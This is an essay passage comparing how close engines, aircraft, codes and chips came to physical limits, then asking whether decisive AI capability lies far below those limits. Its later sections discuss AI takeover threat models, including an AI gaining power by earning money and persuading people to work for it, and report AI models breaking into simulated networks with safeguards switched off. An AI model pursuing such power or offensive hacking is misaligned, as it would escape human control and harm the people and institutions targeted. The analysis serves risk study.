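Today's most efficient heat engines are combined-cycle power stations, which burn gas to drive one turbine and use its hot exhaust to make steam for a second turbine. A Siemens plant in Bavaria reached an efficiency of 60.75 per cent in 2011, up from 58.5 per cent with the previous generation of turbine, according to *Efficiency record of combined cycle power plant* (2011). A French plant with a GE Vernova turbine reached 62.22 per cent in 2016. Guinness World Records' *Most efficient combined cycle power plant* lists 64.18 per cent for Keadby 2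 in England in May 2024. A Chinese unit that joined the grid in late 2025 has an efficiency of 64.15 per cent, according to AKP's *High-efficiency gas turbine boosts low-carbon power supply in China* (2025).

Turbomachinery Magazine's *MHPS’s T-Point 2 enters commercial operation with 60 Hz gas turbine* reports an efficiency above 64 per cent for a plant whose gas enters the turbine at 1,650 °C, or 1,923 kelvin. For those temperatures the Carnot limit is

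1 − 288 ÷ 1,923 ≈ 85 per cent

The efficiency of heat engines has risen at least 64-fold since Newcomen, for two reasons. Running engines hotter raised the limit on their efficiency from 23 to 85 per cent, a factor of 3.7. Better designs raised the fraction of that limit that engines achieved from less than a twentieth to three-quarters, a factor of at least 17.

### Why engines stop short of Carnot's limit

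The figure of 85 per cent assumes that all the heat enters at the highest temperature. In a real turbine, the burner heats air that the compressor has already warmed. If the air starts at T₁ and ends at T₂, the average temperature that matters for efficiency is

(T₂ − T₁) ÷ ln(T₂ ÷ T₁)

If the compressed air enters the burner at about 500 °C, or 773 kelvin, heat is added at an average temperature of about 1,260 kelvin, and the efficiency limit falls to 77 per cent. Friction, leaks and heat lost in the exhaust account for most of the remaining gap between that limit and the engine's actual efficiency.

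Raising the temperature further is difficult because the turbine blades are made of nickel alloys that melt at roughly 1,300 to 1,400 °C, well below the temperature of the gas around them. Ceramic coatings and cool air flowing through channels inside the blades keep them from melting. But air used for cooling does less useful work, so hotter gas brings a smaller net gain. Even a turbine running at 2,000 °C without any extra cooling would raise the limit in this example only from 77 to 79 per cent.

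Engineers consider about 65 per cent the upper limit for the efficiency of thermal power plants, according to Hartmut Spliethoff of the Technical University of Munich, quoted in *Reverion power plant achieves world record efficiency*. Keadby 2 is less than one percentage point below that. GE has said that raising a power station's efficiency by 1 per cent normally takes ten years of development. That looks too pessimistic for recent years, since the record rose by 3.4 percentage points between 2011 and 2024. But that rise cut the fuel needed per unit of electricity by only about 5 per cent, while Watt's improvement had cut fuel use by about half.

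The 65 per cent ceiling applies to engines that first turn the fuel's energy into heat. The company Reverion took the efficiency record from Keadby 2 with a plant based on fuel cells, which turn much of the fuel's chemical energy directly into electricity. Carnot's formula doesn't apply to that step, so a different technology could pass a limit that holds for turbines however good their blades are.

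Electric motors don't have to turn heat into work either, so their efficiency limit is 100 per cent, and large industrial motors already exceed 95. A solar cell made from a single light-absorbing material can convert at most about a third of ordinary sunlight into electricity, because some of the light has too little energy to free an electron and the rest often has more than the cell can use. For silicon the limit is about 29 per cent, and the best silicon cells exceed 27. Cells that stack two materials, each suited to a different part of the spectrum, have already passed the single-material limit, which is well below what thermodynamics allows.

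### Transport

The fastest object people have made is NASA's Parker Solar Probe, which reached 192 kilometres per second on 24 December 2024, according to Guinness World Records' *Fastest spacecraft speed*. This is 0.064 per cent of the speed of light. Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory's *Parker Solar Probe Makes History With Closest Pass to the Sun* (2024) confirms the record.

The sun's gravity gave the probe its speed. A rock that fell towards the sun from far away would pass the same point at about 197 kilometres per second, slightly faster than the probe, so the record shows little about how fast engines can push a spacecraft. The achievement was getting the probe so close to the sun, which took repeated fly-bys of Venus to tighten its orbit, and keeping it working in the heat.

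Passenger aircraft stopped getting faster while still far below the speed of light. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 flew at about 50 kilometres per hour, and by 1960 jet airliners cruised at about 900, an 18-fold increase in 57 years, or just over 5 per cent a year. If the trend had continued, airliners would now fly at about 25,000 kilometres per hour, almost fast enough to stay in orbit. They still cruise at about 900. In 1960 airliners were more than a million times slower than light, but the size of that gap gave no indication of how much faster they would become.

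The speed of sound was the obstacle. As an aircraft approaches it, shock waves form and drag rises sharply. A large subsonic airliner gets about 17 units of lift for each unit of drag, while Concorde, at twice the speed of sound, got about seven. Concorde therefore needed about 2.4 times as much work to move each tonne one kilometre. Its engines were very efficient at that speed, which made up for part of the difference. But it carried only about 100 passengers, so it burned several times as much fuel per passenger.

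Concorde began carrying passengers at supersonic speed in 1976. Many countries banned supersonic flights over land because of the noise, which left few profitable routes. Airlines withdrew Concorde in 2003, after a fatal crash in 2000 and a fall in air travel, and no faster airliner has replaced it.

Passengers also gain less from each increase in speed. Suppose a journey of 5,500 kilometres includes three hours of travelling to and from airports and waiting in them:

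| Speed | Time in the air | Whole journey |
|---|---|---|
| 900 km/h | 6.1 hours | 9.1 hours |
| 2,150 km/h (Concorde) | 2.6 hours | 5.6 hours |
| Speed of light | 0.02 seconds | 3 hours |

Concorde would save three and a half hours. Travelling at the speed of light, half a million times faster than Concorde, would save only another 2.6 hours. Most passengers preferred a cheap ticket, and manufacturers concentrated on making aircraft larger and more economical. Modern airliners are no faster than the first jets but use less than half as much fuel per passenger.

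### What separates the outcomes

Codes, engines and aircraft started at very different distances from their limits. An uncoded radio link needs at most about 13 times the minimum possible power, even if bandwidth is unlimited. Engineers could close most of that gap with a few good ideas and more computation. Newcomen's engine was about 100 times less efficient than a modern Carnot limit, and engineers took three centuries to get within a factor of 1.3 of that limit. Even Concorde, the fastest airliner to enter regular service in the West, was half a million times slower than light.

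However, distance from the physical limit alone doesn't explain where each technology stopped, because engines and aircraft both met a nearer obstacle. The table shows how many times better each technology would have to be to reach that nearer obstacle and its physical limit. The figures for chips use the distance from the Landauer limit and the estimated limit of silicon from earlier sections.

| Technology | Physical limit | Factor remaining | Nearer obstacle | Factor remaining |
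|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting codes | Shannon's formula | 1.01 | None | – |
| Gas power stations | Carnot's formula | 1.3 | Practical ceiling of 65% | 1.01 |
| Silicon solar cells | Best single material | 1.2 | Properties of silicon | 1.1 |
| Airliners | Speed of light | 1.2 million | Speed of sound | 1.2 |
| AI chips (energy efficiency) | Landauer limit | about 3 million | Limits of CMOS silicon | about 300 |

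Some of the nearer obstacles can't be overcome at any price, while others can be if someone pays enough. No amount of money would make an ordinary silicon solar cell exceed silicon's limit, but an airline can fly faster than sound if it pays for the fuel. Where improvement is still possible, whether people pursue it depends on what it costs and what it is worth to them. Space agencies would pay for a few per cent more data, and power companies still pay for small gains in efficiency because a large plant burns so much gas, but few airline passengers would pay several times as much to arrive three hours earlier.

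### Which pattern computing fits

Processor clock speeds, like airliner speeds, rose rapidly and then levelled off. They have stayed at a few billion cycles a second since the early 2000s because faster switching produced too much heat, although quantum mechanics would have allowed far higher speeds. Manufacturers instead put more processors on each chip, which is a little like building larger aircraft, and total computation kept growing.

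The energy efficiency of chips looks more like the efficiency of engines. In both cases, the technology in use has a ceiling well below the physical limit. But power stations are within about 1 per cent of their ceiling, while AI chips would need to improve about 300-fold to reach the estimated limit of silicon. If chips follow engines, they can still improve a lot, but each gain will be harder as they approach the ceiling. If they barely improve again, as Dettmers forecasts, they will be more like airliners, which stopped getting faster because more speed was too expensive.

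Demand gives some reason to doubt that. A passenger needs only one seat on one flight, and a faster flight doesn't shorten the rest of the journey. The owner of a data centre can use more efficient chips to serve more customers or run more AI researchers at the same time. Doubling the operations per joule also halves the energy used by each calculation, however efficient the chip already is, whereas an engine that is 64 per cent efficient can never halve its fuel use again. The comparison with airliners becomes stronger if extra computation stops being useful, or if most of the delay comes from experiments and institutions, which would then be like the three hours a passenger spends at the airport.

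Communications can be compared directly with chips because both have the same minimum energy per bit. With unlimited bandwidth, Shannon's formula requires at least ln 2 units of energy per bit. For thermal noise the unit is kT, so the minimum is kT ln 2, the same as the Landauer limit. When the main antenna of the Galileo space probe failed to open in the early 1990s, engineers reprogrammed its computers with a stronger code. By Costello and Forney's figures, the receiver then needed about 1.2 units per bit, or 1.7 times the minimum.

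The probe's signal shows that a machine can work close to kT ln 2, but only if we count just the energy that reaches the antenna on Earth. Almost all the power that the probe transmitted missed the antenna, and the computers that decoded the signal used vastly more energy per bit than the signal contained. Chip designers can't leave out such energy use, because a chip uses its energy to move data and run circuits.

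AI algorithms might be most similar to error-correcting codes, which are also algorithms. The turbo code appeared 22 years after a speaker declared the field dead, and the idea behind parity-check codes was already available at the time. An expert may be right that one method is exhausted but wrong about the whole field, so we should be cautious about claims that the transformer is nearly optimal.

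But coding theorists knew exactly how much their codes could still improve. No comparable formula gives the least computation needed to learn a subject. The floor in the Chinchilla law is related to Shannon's work, since it estimates how unpredictable text is to an ideal predictor, but it doesn't determine how much compute that predictor would need. Codes also had only about one order of magnitude to gain in power efficiency, while Forethought estimates that AI software has 12 orders of magnitude to gain. Success with codes is weak evidence that people can achieve the much larger gain in AI software.

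### How far to trust the comparison

One objection is that these examples are selected. A writer could cite airliners to argue that distant limits are irrelevant, or error-correcting codes to argue that engineers eventually reach their limits. Technologies with a well-known limit are also more likely to be close to it, because people calculate limits most carefully when they expect to need them.

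Choosing a different technology as the example could give a different picture. Nuclear power has stayed about two orders of magnitude below a physical limit for decades, with no nearer physical barrier in the way. Ordinary reactors extract less than 1 per cent of the energy in mined uranium. Breeder reactors, which turn more of the uranium into usable fuel, could extract many times as much. Several countries have built them, but they remain rare, mainly because uranium is cheap and breeders are expensive.

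The measure also matters. Aviation stagnated in speed but steadily improved in fuel use per passenger. Fuel use per passenger has no clear physical minimum, since moving something horizontally without friction takes no net energy. Reversible computing raises the same difficulty for the Landauer limit.

So we can't use these cases to calculate how often technologies reach their limits, but one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. Airliners show that a technology can stop improving before it reaches a distant limit, and codes show that practical machines can come close to what physics allows. For chips, the costs of particular improvements are better evidence than the history of airliners or codes.

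AI also differs from all these technologies in how much it can contribute to its own improvement, and it already does a growing share of AI research. Early steam engines contributed to some extent, by pumping water out of the mines that supplied their coal. AI's contribution could lower the cost of finding each further gain, which would help most where progress depends on ideas, as it did with communication codes. Cheaper research would have helped Concorde much less, because its designers already knew how to fly at twice the speed of sound and the fuel would still have been expensive.

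## Whether decisive capability lies far below the limits

Airliners changed how people travel without getting anywhere near the speed of light, but the argument that the limits on computing are too distant to matter needs more than large effects. It needs machines to reach decisive capability, which means enough to prevail over the rest of the world in a contest such as a war, long before physics stops them. How much capability that takes depends on whom the machine has to beat:

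1. It could have to beat the best individual humans.
2. It could have to beat human institutions, such as companies, armies and whole fields of research.
3. It could have to beat rivals who also have advanced AI.

### Beating the best humans

Machines have already met the lowest of these standards at many tasks, using very little of the computation that physics allows. A phone can beat the world chess champion while drawing a few watts, less than the 20 or so that the champion's brain uses.

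AI has proved mathematical results that human experts had sought for decades. Besides the proofs of October and November 2026, Genewein and colleagues list a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones. The largest training runs of 2026 probably used about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. At the Landauer ceiling of 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule, such a run would use about 19 kilowatt-hours, roughly what an electric car uses to travel 100 kilometres. The real runs used at least three million times as much energy. Models can therefore prove famous theorems on hardware that is still far from the limits.

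Results from hacking tests are similar. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests whether AI models can break into simulated company networks. Its hardest network, Zero Energy, took five months to build. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed attempt, without human help or a deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, always failed. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Its fastest run took a little over five hours and cost about $50.

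We can use the price to estimate how much computation that involved. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, $168 buys 1,680 kilowatt-hours. If the price at least covered the electricity, and the chips performed about 10¹³ FLOP per joule, the median run used no more than 6 × 10²² FLOP. At the Landauer ceiling, that much computation would take 2,000 joules, about what a kettle uses in a second.

However, the test was easier than a real attack. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the network had automated protection but nobody, human or AI, responding to the intrusion. It was small, with no real users or old equipment, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards. In September, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that one of the two successful models could exploit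 serious flaws in various targets but could not break into fully hardened ones. These results don't conflict, because the two evaluators used different targets. But an attacker that beats a well-built network may still fail against the best-defended ones.

### Outperforming a whole research field

Beating the best person at a task rarely decides anything outside that task. A chess program has no influence on a war, and even an excellent hacker works against organisations with thousands of employees. Genewein and colleagues therefore set a much higher bar for superintelligence. The system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and it must do so in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. They specify 2010 because experts with unlimited technology could build their own superintelligence to solve the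 problem.

Suppose there are 50,000 experts and each brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, the figure Forethought uses for human learning. Ten years is about 3.2 × 10⁸ seconds, so their brains perform

50,000 × 10¹⁵ × 3.2 × 10⁸ ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP

A million chips that each perform 10¹⁵ FLOP per second could do this in 1.6 × 10⁷ seconds, or about half a year, which is 20 times faster than the experts. At one or two kilowatts each, the chips would need one or two gigawatts, a small fraction of the 50 gigawatts that SemiAnalysis expects data centres to add in 2027. At the Landauer ceiling, the calculation would use about 150 kilowatt-hours, enough to charge a large electric car twice.

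The result is very sensitive to its assumptions:

| Assumption | Time on a million chips |
|---|---|
| As above | 6 months |
| Experts' brains count only during 2,000 working hours a year | 6 weeks |
| A brain performs 10¹³ operations a second | 2 days |
| A brain performs 10¹⁷ operations a second | 50 years |
| Chips achieve 10 per cent of their peak rate | 5 years |

The most important assumption is that somebody has an algorithm that does as much with each operation as an expert's brain does. If the algorithm needed 100 times as many operations, the work would take 50 years on the same chips. The calculation doesn't show how to write such an algorithm, or that today's models are nearly that efficient at tasks that require judgement.

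The calculation also assumes that the copies work together as well as the experts do. With 20 chips for each of 50,000 copies, every copy would have to think 20 times faster than a person. If the algorithm couldn't run that fast, the owner could run a million copies at human speed instead. But a million workers might not finish in six months what 50,000 finish in ten years, because some steps have to wait for others and a larger group has more work to divide and check.

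A developer can train a model once and copy it, which saves a great deal of training compute. Forethought estimates that a human lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ FLOP, so educating 50,000 experts separately would take 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, three times as much as their ten years of work.

Even this bar is far below humanity as a whole. On the same assumptions, matching the brains of the world's roughly ten million researchers would take about ten million chips, and matching all eight billion people would take eight billion. At a kilowatt each, the eight billion chips would use more than twice the world's electricity, although a machine at the Landauer ceiling could perform the same operations with about 270 kilowatts. Present hardware could therefore plausibly match a research field if the algorithms were good enough, but it could not match everyone at once unless the algorithms were much better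 than brains.

### Why capability is not power

The expert calculation covers only thinking. Institutions also have money, factories, weapons and legal authority, and a machine that out-thinks them doesn't automatically get any of these. It runs in a data centre that other people supply with electricity and can switch off. Somebody has to build and test its designs, and organisations can be slow to act on its advice. Genewein and colleagues point out that even progress far beyond the human level would not guarantee a cure for ageing or the ability to rearrange matter at will.

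Yudkowsky and Soares cite the Spanish conquistadors in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to show that a small lead can be enough. Hernán Cortés took the Aztec capital in 1521 with about a thousand Spaniards, but he also had tens of thousands of local allies, and smallpox had already killed many of the defenders. His technology mattered, but it would not have been enough on its own.

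The example still gives some support to their conclusion. Cortés didn't need to arrive with an army, because he could recruit one from the Aztecs' enemies. An AI that could earn money and persuade people to work for it might acquire power in the same way. How much capability this takes depends on how willing people are to cooperate with the AI, so we can't work it out by counting operations.

### Forecasting and persuasion

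Predicting events and persuading people would both help a machine acquire power. If either ability has a ceiling just above the human level, extra computation will add little to it.

Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability they gave and the outcome. An outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. *Foresight Arena* (2026) quotes scores of 0.121 for the general public and 0.096 for superforecasters, people with exceptionally good records. By this measure, the best human forecasters are only about a fifth better than the general public.

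A perfect score is 0, but no forecaster can average 0 on events that depend on chance. If an event has a true probability of p, even an ideal forecaster scores p(1 − p) on average, which is about 0.098 when p is 11 per cent. If every question were like this, superforecasters would already be at the limit. But if someone with better judgement could have known most of the answers in advance, there would be plenty of room for improvement. Nobody knows the true probabilities, so we can't determine from the scores which is the case.

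AI has recently caught up with the best human forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson 2026) describes a contest between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots on the forecasting site Metaculus. The professionals won by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 that summer. The last difference is far too small to be statistically significant. Four of the professionals still beat every individual bot. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville 2026) reports that the operator of another test, ForecastBench, found in July that AI agents were probably level with skilled humans. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but had argued a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best forecasters.

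The bots' progress slowed just as they drew level. That could mean both teams are close to a ceiling, but the change between spring and summer is also small enough to be noise. We will know more if the bots pull ahead or stay level for several more seasons.

Some people think AI forecasters have already overtaken human ones. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes meeting the founder of a company whose AI had reportedly turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months, and another founder who reported beating the stock market by 25 per cent. Alexander believes them. A gambler who made only fair bets would have at most a 1 in 57,000 chance of turning $35 into $2 million, so any particular trader is unlikely to do it by luck alone. But prediction markets have many traders, and we mostly hear from the winners.

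Even if the stories are true, they don't require forecasts far better than a human's. A trader makes money whenever its estimates are better than the market's, and the gains from a small edge on each bet compound. *Complexity no Bar to AI* notes that the range of human intelligence is narrow in absolute terms, yet small differences within it have large effects on people's careers and wealth. Profits can therefore be large even if accuracy can't improve much, at least until other traders have equally good systems.

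The evidence on persuasion is thinner. Fogelson and colleagues say it might be bounded or unbounded in the terms people care about, but offer no data to settle which. The share of an audience that agrees with a speaker can't exceed 100 per cent, and people can refuse to listen. But a modest ability could still be decisive where opinion is closely divided. In an election split 51 to 49, changing the minds of just over one voter in a hundred changes the winner. Both sides can use AI, though, and voters who hear equally skilful arguments from each may not change their minds.

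### Defenders with AI

Computer security is the best-documented case of both sides using AI, and so far attackers seem to find it easier to use. Martin (2026) reports an explanation from Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. An attacker's program either gets in or it doesn't, which gives an automated system a clear signal to work with. Defence often has no such signal. A failed attack does the attacker little harm, but a defensive mistake can shut down the system it was meant to protect, so a person has to weigh each defensive action.

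Cheap attempts add to this advantage. Suppose a defended network stopped 99 per cent of attempts like those in AISI's test. An attacker who made 300 independent attempts at $168 each would spend about $50,000 and have a 95 per cent chance of getting in at least once. In practice the attempts wouldn't be independent, because an alert defender would learn from the early ones.

Defenders can also attack their own networks for the same price and repair the weaknesses they find. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that developers of the Linux kernel fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month of 2026. It also reports that the NCSC's head credits AI with making such repairs faster than ever, though he expected a sharp rise in attacks. By late November, the NCSC had seen a marked increase in AI-assisted attacks since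 September, but they exploited only familiar weaknesses, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026).

Direct contests between AI agents haven't clearly favoured attack or defence. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) had agents do both in the same competition. When defenders had to keep the system running to succeed, attackers had no statistically significant advantage. This shows that attackers needn't always win, but the contest left out much of what makes real defence difficult, such as the months some hospitals take to install a security fix.

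A theoretical model in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) is less encouraging for defenders. It treats cyber conflict as a race in which both sides' abilities grow, and finds that the attackers' advantage in rare failures affecting many institutions at once compounds over time. The paper therefore recommends building systems that prevent such failures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats the overall balance between attackers and defenders as uncertain and partly a matter of choice, since it depends on who gets access to the best models and which research gets funding.

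The balance also varies between targets. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) argues that the defensive benefits go to those who can afford and operate the most capable systems. Poorly funded organisations with old computers face stronger attackers without getting stronger defences, and so do countries that another government cuts off from the best models. An AI could therefore do enormous damage by breaking into weak targets and still be unable to enter the military systems it would need to control to win a war.

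### Beating rivals who also have AI

If both sides keep improving, no fixed level of capability guarantees victory. In games like Hex, the chance of winning depends on the ratio between the two players' training compute, so multiplying both amounts by a million doesn't change either player's chances. Each side therefore benefits from more compute until one of them plays perfectly.

The ratio depends on how far behind the rival is and how fast compute grows. In AISI's tests during 2025, open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best models by six to ten months. AISI has since found a smaller gap, though it warns that this may not hold for the big jumps in hacking ability during 2026. The table shows what an eight-month lead would be worth if a real contest worked like Hex, where strength grows as compute to the power 1.25, or like Connect Four, where the exponent is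 0.55:

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Leader's advantage in compute | Chance of winning, as in Hex | Chance of winning, as in Connect Four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 2.5-fold | 76% | 62% |
| 10-fold | 4.6-fold | 87% | 70% |
| 100-fold | 22-fold | 98% | 84% |

Nobody has measured this exponent for war or cyber conflict, so the percentages are only illustrations. They do show that the same lead in months gives a larger advantage when progress is faster. If AI greatly accelerated its own development, a lead too short to matter today might become decisive.

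A lead also gives its holder time to act. If the leader had a system that met Genewein and colleagues' standard, a million chips running it could do about 13 years of a research field's thinking in eight months. Rivals could still respond, since their own systems would be only eight months behind, and the leader would still need to turn its designs into working equipment. The lead would probably end before the leader could produce weapons that take years to manufacture, but it might last long enough to produce software.

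In this kind of contest, the physical limits do matter, because their distance determines how long a technological lead can last. Suppose two rivals have the same amount of energy, but one is always eight months ahead in chips and algorithms. When the leader reaches the limits of both, it can't improve them any further, and the rival catches up eight months later. After that, how much computation each side has depends on how much energy and material it controls. If the leader used its years in the lead to take control of more of either, its advantage could be permanent.

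### Which contests have no fixed threshold

Extra computation can matter all the way to the physical limits when rivals act directly against each other, each can respond to the other's improvements, and neither is close to perfect play. Financial trading is an example, because each trader's profit comes largely from the errors of others. Cyber conflict against active defenders is another. Genewein and colleagues expect cheap older models to be enough for much of the world's work, except in adversarial situations, where they expect falling costs to lead both attackers and defenders to use far more AI.

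Contests with a single prize are a more extreme case. Fogelson and colleagues note that if a government gives a contract to whichever system scores highest, the developer with slightly more compute could win every time, even when all the scores are approaching the same maximum. But if luck affects the scores by more than the gap between the systems, the leader wins only a little more than half the time.

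Other contests do have a threshold. Fogelson and colleagues argue that, for some dangerous abilities, most of the harm becomes possible once a model passes a certain level, such as being able to reliably run a phishing campaign (mass fraud by deceptive messages), and that a much better model adds less. Restricting a rival's chips would then only delay the danger, because better hardware and algorithms would eventually take the rival past the threshold despite the restriction. Where only relative strength matters, the same restriction could preserve a lead for as long as it stayed in force.

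Defenders can also benefit from thresholds, as they do when an encryption key is long enough. Similarly, a program contains a finite number of flaws, so if developers fixed them all, a better attacker would gain nothing by searching it. But developers keep adding new code, and the attacker can look for a different way in.

Nuclear deterrence works similarly. A country with well-hidden missile submarines can deter a far more capable enemy, because the enemy would have to find nearly all of them before it could attack safely. If AI made the sea easier to search, the country would need better ways to hide its submarines, and relative capability would matter again.
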